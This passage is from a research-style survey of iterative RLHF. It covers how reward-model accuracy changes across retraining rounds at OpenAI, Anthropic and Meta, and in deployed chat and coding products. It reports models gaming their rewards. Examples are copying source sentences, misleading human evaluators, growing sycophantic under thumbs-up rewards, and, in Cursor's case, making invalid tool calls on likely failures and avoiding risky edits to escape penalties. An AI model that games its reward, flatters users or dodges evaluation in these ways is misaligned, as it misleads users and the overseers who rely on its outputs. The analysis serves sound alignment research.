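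In the offline version, annotators saw only the original model's answers. In the online version, they labelled the current policy's answers throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. By the halfway point of policy training, annotators had supplied three quarters of the labels scheduled for after the start.

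Online labels made no clear difference to the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the online policy won 50% of comparisons with the offline one on cheerfulness and 52% on descriptiveness. These policies stayed within about 10 nats of the original model, so the first comparisons probably still covered their answers. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, the online policy won 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts.)

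Chance differences between training runs could explain much of this advantage. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 30,000 online labels beat the one trained with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so chance can apparently shift a win rate by about 10 points. The online advantage was 14 or 15 points. The researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labels.

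The online policies also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Annotators still preferred their summaries to the human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases. Copying does keep a summary accurate, and when the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries had no unsupported statements. But the researchers concluded that some annotators had used copying as a quick test of accuracy and paid less attention to the rest. Retraining could not correct this, because annotators favored copying in the new labels too.

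Scale's quality checks were poorly suited to a changing policy. The company mixed test questions with known answers into the annotators' work, using outputs from the original model. As the policy changed, the test questions became distinguishable from the real ones and no longer measured how well annotators judged the current policy's outputs. By the time Scale identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in separate batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

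### Four generations of reward models for summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took up this recommendation for Reddit summaries. They trained annotators themselves, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and retrained the reward model on all the labels each time. The published label counts show how the data changed over four generations:

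| Reward model | Comparisons | Comparisons with an answer from a PPO-trained policy | Distance of those policies from their starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 | |
| Second | 41,914 | 0 | |
| Third | 47,145 | 2,599 | 1.8 nats |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 14,680 | 1.8 to 19 nats |

The researchers tested the third-generation reward model for overoptimisation by training policies against it with different KL penalties and having annotators compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with heavier training. For the most heavily trained policies, including one about 250 nats from its starting point, the reward model's predictions tended to be the opposite of people's preferences. The reward model's training data included PPO summaries, but these were only 1.8 nats from the starting policy.

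The fourth generation added about 12,000 comparisons involving policies 4 to 19 nats away, which roughly covers the distance the final policies travelled before stopping at 14 and 18 nats. The published PPO curve covers only the third generation, so it does not show how much further a policy could safely have moved with the fourth. In a separate test, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, which implies that the 37% increase between the third and fourth generations would, on its own, have added about half a point.

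Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the final reward models matched a labeller's choice between two summaries by the same policy. The table gives standard errors and includes ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a reference summary.

| Agreement with a labeller | 1.3B starting policy | 6.7B starting policy | 6.7B policy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
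| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE | 57.7% ± 1.3 | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |

The 6.7-billion-parameter policy had trained against the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, whose training data contained none of that policy's answers. The 62.3% is therefore a rare published example of the entry just to the right of the diagonal in the accuracy table, which gives a reward model's accuracy on answers from the policy it helped to train. The reward model was about 7 points less accurate on these answers than on those from the starting policy of the same size.

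Agreement between labellers fell by about 10 points on the same pairs. After correcting for label noise as described earlier, the reward model ordered about 84%, 81% and 77% of pairs correctly in the three columns. The last estimate is very uncertain, since moving the labellers' agreement rate up or down by one standard error changes it to 72% or 91%. The reward model may therefore have become somewhat worse or not worse at all.

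A bias toward longer summaries remained through all four generations. When people improved a summary by editing it and the edit made it longer, the final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher about as often as people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only about two thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three quarters of the time.

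### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2022 project collected conversations instead of single answers. At each turn, a crowdworker saw two replies from models with 52 billion parameters, chose one and continued the conversation. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues collected three sets of comparisons:

- The base set had 44,000 comparisons of the starting policy's replies.
- The best-of-$n$ set had 52,000. The starting policy usually wrote 16 replies, and a reward model trained on the base set chose which to show.
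- The online set had 22,000 comparisons that included replies from RLHF policies, which the researchers updated roughly once a week for about five weeks.

They also collected 44,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, but none of these came from the online phase. The final reward model trained on everything. Its accuracies belong in the bottom row of the accuracy table:

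| Reward model trained on | Base pairs | Best-of-$n$ pairs | Online pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | not published | not published | not published |
| Base and best-of-$n$ sets | not published | not published | not published |
| All three sets | 74% | 70% | 67% |

The bottom row compares one reward model across different kinds of reply, so it cannot show how much worse an older reward model would have done on the online pairs, or how much retraining recovered. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart. It may instead reflect less training on such replies, since the online set supplied only about 14% of the training comparisons.

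Two details make the 67% hard to compare with on-policy accuracies elsewhere. Crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. If such comparisons became more common over time, this removed more hard cases from the later sets. The researchers also ran several policies at once, partly to keep the replies varied, and replies from two different policies may be easier to rank than two from the same one.

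### Reliability at high scores

The project's concern about high-scoring replies rested on several tests. In the simplest, the researchers kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and the reward model's accuracy fell as they raised it. Bai and colleagues give two possible reasons besides the shortage of high-quality training data mentioned earlier. Sophisticated replies take more ability to judge, and two high-scoring replies have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated reward model, which should predict probabilities near 50% for such pairs. Falling accuracy is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration. On ordinary pairs, the helpfulness reward models were very well calibrated.

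The researchers also tested for overoptimisation without new human labels. They split the comparisons from before the online phase into halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one, the training reward model, and scored its replies with the other, the test reward model. In the main example, the two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to training. This method detects errors that depend on which comparisons a reward model was trained on, but it misses errors common to both halves, since the same crowdworkers labelled the same kinds of reply in each.

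The most direct test used people. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the final online run, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, where one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. They then compared four estimates of how much the policy had improved:

1. the reward model's average score on held-out prompts during training;
2. its average score on the conversations in which crowdworkers tested the snapshots;
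3. the Elo scores that result if the reward model's choices replace the crowdworkers' choices in those conversations;
4. the Elo scores from the crowdworkers' own choices.

The first estimate, made on held-out prompts, was much too high. Using the crowdworkers' conversations instead removed a significant part of the error. On held-out prompts, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, while in the human tests the snapshots wrote every reply. A chat policy's earlier replies become part of its later prompts, so training the policy changes the prompts as well as the answers, even if users keep asking the same questions.

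Using the reward model's choices instead of its scores made no significant difference. Even when it only had to pick a winner, the reward model favoured the newer snapshots more than people did. A developer cannot fix this kind of error by rescaling the scores.

### Newer comparisons at equal cost

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to earlier ones, but the online policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies that differed only in the comparisons used to train their reward models. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 base comparisons, and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three sets, a nearly equal total. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

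This is the control that the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues lacked, and it used human labels. It is good evidence that, for a fixed labelling budget, comparing improved replies is more useful than comparing more of the starting policy's replies.

The experiment leaves some other explanations open. The prompts for policy training came partly from the same comparisons, so the two policies trained on different prompts. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved, so the newer labels may also have been better. Best-of-$n$ and RLHF replies together made up two thirds of the mixed data, so the experiment does not show how much weekly RLHF added beyond a single round of best-of-$n$ sampling.

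The researchers' scaling formula suggests how little the amount of data mattered here. For helpfulness comparisons collected before the online phase, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model and $D$ the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1 point, close to the 1.1 points in OpenAI's summary project. Adding the 22,000 online comparisons to the 96,000 earlier ones would add only 0.3 points through volume. If weekly collection helped by more than that, it did so because of which replies people compared.

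### Fourteen batches at Meta

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes far more labels, with 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and produced five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The first four used rejection sampling, in which the latest policy wrote several answers to each prompt and the next version trained on the ones with the highest reward. After V4, Meta added PPO on top of rejection sampling.

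Each version started again from the base model, but versions up to V3 learned only from the previous version's answers, which made V3 worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Later versions also trained on the best answers from all earlier rounds. The researchers report that this brought a considerable improvement, but they give no figures. The result resembles the benefit that Wolf and colleagues found in keeping old comparisons for the reward model, although here the older data was used to train the policy.

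Touvron and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when it has not seen the latest policy's answers. They therefore collected new comparisons before each version. They do not publish a frozen reward model's accuracy from batch to batch, which would show how quickly accuracy declined in their own loop.

Meta does publish the final reward models' accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons from each batch. On average, the helpfulness model matched 63.2% of annotators' choices on the helpfulness test, and the safety model matched 64.5% on the safety test. GPT-4, which had not been trained on Meta's labels, scored 58.6% on the helpfulness test and 58.1% on the safety test.

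These accuracies depend heavily on how strongly annotators preferred one answer:

| Annotator's judgement of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | Safety model, safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Over the 14 batches, the share of nearly equal pairs rose sharply and the share of clear preferences fell. This change alone could lower accuracy substantially. Suppose, using invented shares, that the four levels of preference, from strongest to weakest, made up 30%, 35%, 25% and 10% of an early batch, and 10%, 25%, 35% and 30% of a late one. If the helpfulness model's accuracy at each level stayed the same, its overall accuracy would fall from 69% to 63%. Reporting accuracy by strength of preference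 in every round would remove most of this effect, as long as annotators kept using the labels in the same way.

Meta also used the strength of preference in training, by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m)}}$$

The margin was larger for stronger preferences. If the preferred answer leads by 1 point, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training keeps widening the gap. Margins improved accuracy on clearly different answers, but large margins reduced accuracy on similar ones. Similar answers become more common in later batches, so a margin setting that suits early batches may suit later ones less well.

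The reward models' accuracy rose as Meta added batches to the training data. Larger models did better with a similar amount of data, and neither trend had levelled off. These results apparently come from the pooled test set, which includes pairs from every batch. A reward model trained on the first few batches had seen few answers like those in the later test pairs, so each added batch both increased the amount of training data and made it cover more of the test set.

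The company checked for overoptimisation by also scoring its policies with a reward model trained on public comparisons. The researchers found that its scores did not diverge from those of their own reward models, and suggested that frequent updates might be the reason. Yet their own reward models favoured Llama 2 over ChatGPT by more than GPT-4 did as a judge, and even GPT-4 gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. In the human evaluation, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. The evaluations used different prompts, so the gap is only rough evidence that the automatic judges overrated Llama 2.

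### What changed along with the data

None of these projects set out to measure a reward model's accuracy across rounds, and developers changed whatever they thought would improve the product:

| | OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Anthropic, 2022 | Llama 2, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 11,000 to 65,000 comparisons | Three sets added in turn | 14 batches, generally growing |
| Reward model | Two sizes, with improved settings and data cleaning | Longer context for the online model | Several sizes and data mixtures |
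| Prompts | Reddit posts throughout | New conversations with each policy | From simple to complex, with more turns |
| Annotators | New hires, and poor performers dismissed | Changing group, probably improving | More people, with more practice |
| Policy training | Best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO | Best-of-$n$ sampling, then PPO | Rejection sampling, then PPO as well |

Of these changes, more data and larger reward models raise measured accuracy, while closer pairs and more complex prompts lower it. Steady accuracy across rounds could therefore mean that little changed, or that the reward model improved a lot while the test became much harder.

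The summary project could check whether annotators' standards had shifted, because most batches included comparisons between the same starting policy's summaries and human-written ones. A shift would have changed the annotators' preference between these two sources, but that preference stayed about the same throughout. This check would not detect a change that affected only judgements of RLHF summaries.

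Meta could have separated several of the other factors with little new labeling. It had held-out comparisons from each of 14 batches and had trained reward models throughout the project. Scoring every batch with every saved reward model would complete the accuracy table without new labels. Refitting each reward model on the same number of comparisons would separate the effect of newer answers from the effect of more data. Asking current annotators to judge some old pairs again would reveal changes in their standards and require a few thousand labels.

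### How much annotators agree

Agreement rates between annotators estimate the noise ceiling described earlier. Chance agreement was 25% in the early OpenAI project, where annotators chose among four answers, and 50% in the other projects, where they chose between two.

| Project and task | Two annotators | Annotator and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful text | 38% | 44% | 62% |
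| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 69% | 77% | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues, conversations | not published | about 63% | not published |

All these figures come entirely or mostly from early models' answers. Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on the original model's answers, and the row for Stiennon and colleagues uses summaries by a starting policy. Labellers agreed on only 60% of the pairs from the trained summary policy, as the earlier table showed.

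Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time across the summary project's training data. If their errors were independent, the formula given earlier puts the ceiling on a reward model's agreement with them at about 83%, so a model that only matches the 72% rate still has room to improve.

Low agreement with researchers is a different problem from noise. In the first project, annotators agreed with one another about Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers. This would happen if they shared a standard that the researchers did not intend, such as rewarding copied sentences. Collecting more labels from the same people makes a reward model better at predicting their standard without correcting it. At Anthropic, the reward model agreed with crowdworkers more than the researchers did, as expected, since it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices.

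Agreement among annotators at Meta varied with the models being compared. The researchers measured it with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. For helpfulness, AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, with the lowest values where two models were about equally good. For the safety of Llama 2's answers, it averaged 0.92. Annotators may therefore still label safety consistently in late rounds, when their judgements of helpfulness have become noisy.

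### When annotators agree on the wrong answer

Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying is unhelpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The reward models had a similar weakness. In their three most confident mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they preferred a polished reply with misleading information to an honest admission of ignorance. They made these mistakes despite an overall score of 86% on the test, well above an average human score of 75%.

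Policy training can make such errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people evaluated trained models' answers on question-answering and programming tasks, where the researchers could check whether the answers were correct. The paper concluded that training with an imperfect reward taught the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

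The study also trained models with a perfect reward, given only when an answer was correct or, in programming, when the program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. For question answering, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answer, and evaluators who found an explanation unconvincing often said they were unsure. Approval and correctness can therefore each rise without the other. A developer who relied on approval alone would have seen little benefit from training with the perfect reward.

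In iterative RLHF, retraining can therefore make a reward model agree with its labels more often but pick the correct answer less often. Suppose that every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and that annotators all choose the correct one unless the wrong one is convincing, in which case they all choose the wrong one. By round 3, policy training has made 40% of the wrong answers convincing. The first reward model, which was trained on few such answers, picks the correct answer in 85% of ordinary pairs and 60% of pairs with a convincing wrong answer. After retraining on the new labels, the model picks the correct answer in 90% and 25% of these pairs, respectively. Across all pairs, its agreement with the labels has risen from 67% to 84%, while its accuracy has fallen from 75% to 64%.

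| On round 3 pairs | Matches the label | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 67% | 75% |
| Retrained reward model | 84% | 64% |

Retraining has raised the reward model's accuracy by 17 points against the labels but lowered it by 11 against the truth. Extra labels for each pair would not expose the problem, because these annotators always agree. The next policy would then train against a reward model that gives convincing errors higher scores.

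### Better labels

Some of the disagreement in these projects came from haste or overlooked details, which more careful work can fix. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons when they worked alone, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The project still usually collected only one label per pair, to cover more pairs. This is sensible while errors are random and pairs are easy, but less so in later rounds, when more labels are close to coin flips.

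The way annotators work can also expose mistakes that agreement rates miss. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers read each summary and write down what they thought it meant before they saw the original post. This step exposed gaps in ambiguous summaries that readers who already know the story tend to fill in. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with an answer instead of picking the best one. Two people may agree that an answer has certain faults even if they disagree about which matters most.

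Stiennon and colleagues proposed training models to help annotators quickly and accurately evaluate answers that people cannot easily judge. With this help, a hurried annotator could catch a broken link or a false statement they would otherwise miss. But annotators could also all miss the same errors as the model helping them, which would raise their agreement without making the labels more accurate. Developers can test for this on tasks with checkable answers by running the programs or looking up the facts for a sample of pairs in each round, then comparing both the labels and the reward model's choices with the results.

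## Records from products in use

The laboratory projects judged their policies mainly by annotators' choices, the same kind of evidence they had used to train their reward models. A company with a released product can also observe how users behave when the model changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a Meta model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

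### Meta's development cycle

Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured in two ways. Breadth measures how regularly users are active during a test, and depth measures how much the active users do. Neither can be calculated for a single answer, so Meta trained reward models on annotators' judgements of which answers were more engaging. After the launch, the cycle worked as follows:

1. Meta logs conversations with the current model, filters them for privacy and safety, and selects a varied sample.
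2. Annotators compare pairs of answers. Meta discards some pairs whose answers differ in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to rely on these features.
3. Meta retrains the reward models, which start from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on all the comparisons so far.
4. Meta uses rejection sampling to collect high-scoring answers to recent prompts. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on these answers and other data, then trains it with DPO and reinforcement learning.
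5. After offline tests, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model and others keep the current one. Each group typically gets 10% of traffic.

Meta trained two kinds of reward model. The pointwise model gives each answer its own score, like the reward models described so far. The pairwise model takes two answers together and predicts which one annotators would prefer. Because its prediction does not have to be a difference between two scores, it can represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

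Meta used only the pointwise model to guide reinforcement learning, but it used both the pointwise and pairwise models to estimate how often a new version's answers beat the previous version's. The pairwise model may not share a quirk that a policy exploits in the pointwise model. Anthropic's separate training and test reward models served a similar purpose, but they learned from different comparisons. Meta's two models probably shared many errors because they started from the same base model and used the same pool of comparisons.

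### Reward-model accuracy by batch

Nie and colleagues publish the kind of accuracy table that the laboratory projects lacked. It covers four pointwise reward models, each trained on all the data up to its date. In the first set of results, annotators judged answers in existing conversations:

| Reward model | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
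| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

In the second set, annotators chatted with the characters themselves:

| Reward model | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
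| October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The frozen September model's accuracy fell 15 points on the next month's pairs from existing conversations and was no better than chance on later interactive pairs. The retrained models' accuracy on pairs from their own month stayed level in the first table and rose overall in the second. Retraining also preserved accuracy on older pairs, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant.

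The benefit of retraining may be smaller than it looks, because the paper does not say whether the test pairs were kept out of the training data. Accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points when a batch entered the training set and then changed little, as it would if the models had partly memorised the pairs. Batches with very different characters or prompts could produce the same pattern. The entries above the diagonal avoid this problem, because those reward models were trained before the later batches existed. They are good evidence that a reward model ranks the next month's pairs poorly, though not all of those answers came from the newest policy.

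Label noise also affects these figures. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training a pointwise reward model on these data raised its accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Accuracy against one randomly chosen label per pair barely changed, from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%, so a test with only one label per pair would have hidden most of the improvement.

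### Eight releases and one failure

The next table compares the A/B results with the reward models' predictions. Changes in engagement are percentages with approximate 95% margins of error, and win rates show how often a reward model preferred the new version's answers to the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Pointwise win rate, user prompts | Pairwise win rate, user prompts | Pointwise win rate, internal prompts |
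|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% | not published | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% | not published | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% | not published | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% | not published | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 66.8% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 59.9% | 57.3% |
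| V14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 4.0 | 68.1% | 64.0% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight releases improved both measures. The paper's detailed figures show that six did, and only four of those had statistically significant improvements on both.

V12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate on user prompts, but engagement depth fell. On prompts from internal testing, the reward model rated the previous version higher. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overoptimised the policy, pushing it into a region where the reward model was unreliable. The pairwise model also picked V12 on two thirds of user prompts, so it did not reveal the problem.

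Average accuracy on new data does not explain the failure either. The dates suggest that Meta trained V12 against the November reward model, which was more accurate on the next batch than either of the two earlier models had been.

The reward for V12 may also have differed from those for earlier versions. Nie and colleagues cite V12's failure as a reason to stop using predictions of user reactions directly in reinforcement learning, which suggests that V12 was trained on them. They also blame the failure on excessive emojis, but their detailed figures show emojis in 16.7% of V12's answers, compared with 20.2% of V10's. In a separate test, the average number of emojis more than doubled over 120 training steps even when emojis were hidden from the reward model. The policy was apparently copying them from earlier turns in the conversation, so correcting the reward model would not have stopped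 it from using them.

After V12, Meta adopted a rule that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, with 60% as the ideal. The rule is based on eight releases and one failure. V11 and V14 both exceeded 65% on user prompts, yet had the two largest gains in breadth. The paper says V13 to V15 followed the rule, although it lists 68.1% for V14.

A large difference between the win rates on user prompts and internal prompts is a more convincing warning sign. The win rate on user prompts was higher by 27 points for V12, 11 points for V14 and 3 points for V11. But one failure is too little evidence to set a reliable limit on this difference.

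V14 gained more breadth than V11 but less depth, and better language matching may partly explain this. From V13 to V14, the model's rate of answering Spanish users in Spanish rose from 58% to 92%, and its rate of matching Hindi written in Latin letters rose from 45% to 90%. The reward model had been biased towards English answers to Hindi prompts, so Meta collected extra comparisons to correct it. People who get answers in the wrong language have little reason to come back, so fixing this could increase breadth without making conversations better in general.

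### What an A/B test can show

An A/B test measures an outcome that the reward model was not trained on. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, so a difference in engagement too large to be due to chance must come from the change being tested. Meta learned from an A/B test that V12 was worse than its reward models had predicted.

A/B tests can also isolate one part of the loop. Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%, so prompts in a chat product go out of date, as answers do.

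Comparisons between whole releases are harder to interpret because many things change at once. V9 introduced image generation, which Nie and colleagues credit with a 1.7% gain in breadth, about as much as the whole release gained. V9's result therefore provides little evidence about its reward model.

Users' habits can distort the results as well. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that long-term users of the role-play app Talkie sometimes rejected a better model because a familiar character suddenly sounded different. MiniMax therefore built a way to test new models on characters that users had not yet met. Because users disagree about what makes a good answer, it also developed an offline test for clear errors, such as replies that are out of character.

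High engagement does not show that a chatbot is truthful or good for its users. A user may talk to it for longer because it is helpful, flattering or hard to leave. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

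### User reactions as rewards

Users react to far more answers than annotators could label, so developers have also tried training on those reactions. In 2023, Chai Research trained a reward model to predict whether users would retry an answer or end the conversation. The company used the model to choose among several answers, which improved user retention by more than 30%.

Meta trained reward models to predict user signals such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. These models ranked versions similarly to the main reward model, but Nie and colleagues found several biases. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model said goodbye or flattered them. They rarely gave one to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later. The reward models could also predict the rating from the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood, without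 evaluating the answer. Meta therefore used these predictions only to help rank answers in rejection sampling.

The same reaction can also mean opposite things in different products. Meta counted another message from the user as a good sign, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, a 2026 study of search on the Chinese platform RedNote, treats fewer reformulated queries as evidence that the first answer met the user's needs.

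In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

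An invented example shows how combining rewards can cause this. Suppose the main reward model scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a model trained on thumbs ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The honest answer gets the higher combined score only if the thumbs model has less than a third of the total weight. Raising its weight above a third reverses the ranking, but both models still predict their own labels as accurately as before, so testing each one's accuracy separately would not reveal the reversal.

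OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these users were also more likely to return daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released it because of the positive user data. The A/B test could not correct the error because it measured the same short-term approval that the new reward encouraged.

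This account covers one update and gives no reward weights or accuracy figures, so it cannot show how the reward model's reliability changed between rounds. The user ratings may also have amplified an existing tendency toward sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of fully open models and found that it arose mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before preference training.

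A later model from another company was similarly preferred to its predecessor despite being more sycophantic. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model, trained with AI models as reward models, won 64.78% of blind comparisons with its predecessor on live traffic. Gizmodo reported from the model card that the sycophancy score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the mode. These figures do not show that the reward caused the increase.

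### Updates every few hours

The coding company Cursor updates its reward data much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the current policy. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

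The policy exploited faults in the reward even with fresh data. Cursor originally discarded examples where the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that the model was editing less.

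Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to detect than simulated tasks do. But in these two cases, the developers had to find the fault and rewrite the reward, because collecting more reactions under the old rules would have reinforced the same behaviour.

### An error that spread across releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows that errors can also outlast the reward that caused them. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

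The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions. During training, however, goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. OpenAI believes that reusing the model's answers as training data made the mentions even more frequent.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many answers with these words. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Developers who train on earlier model outputs therefore need to correct the stored data as well as the reward.
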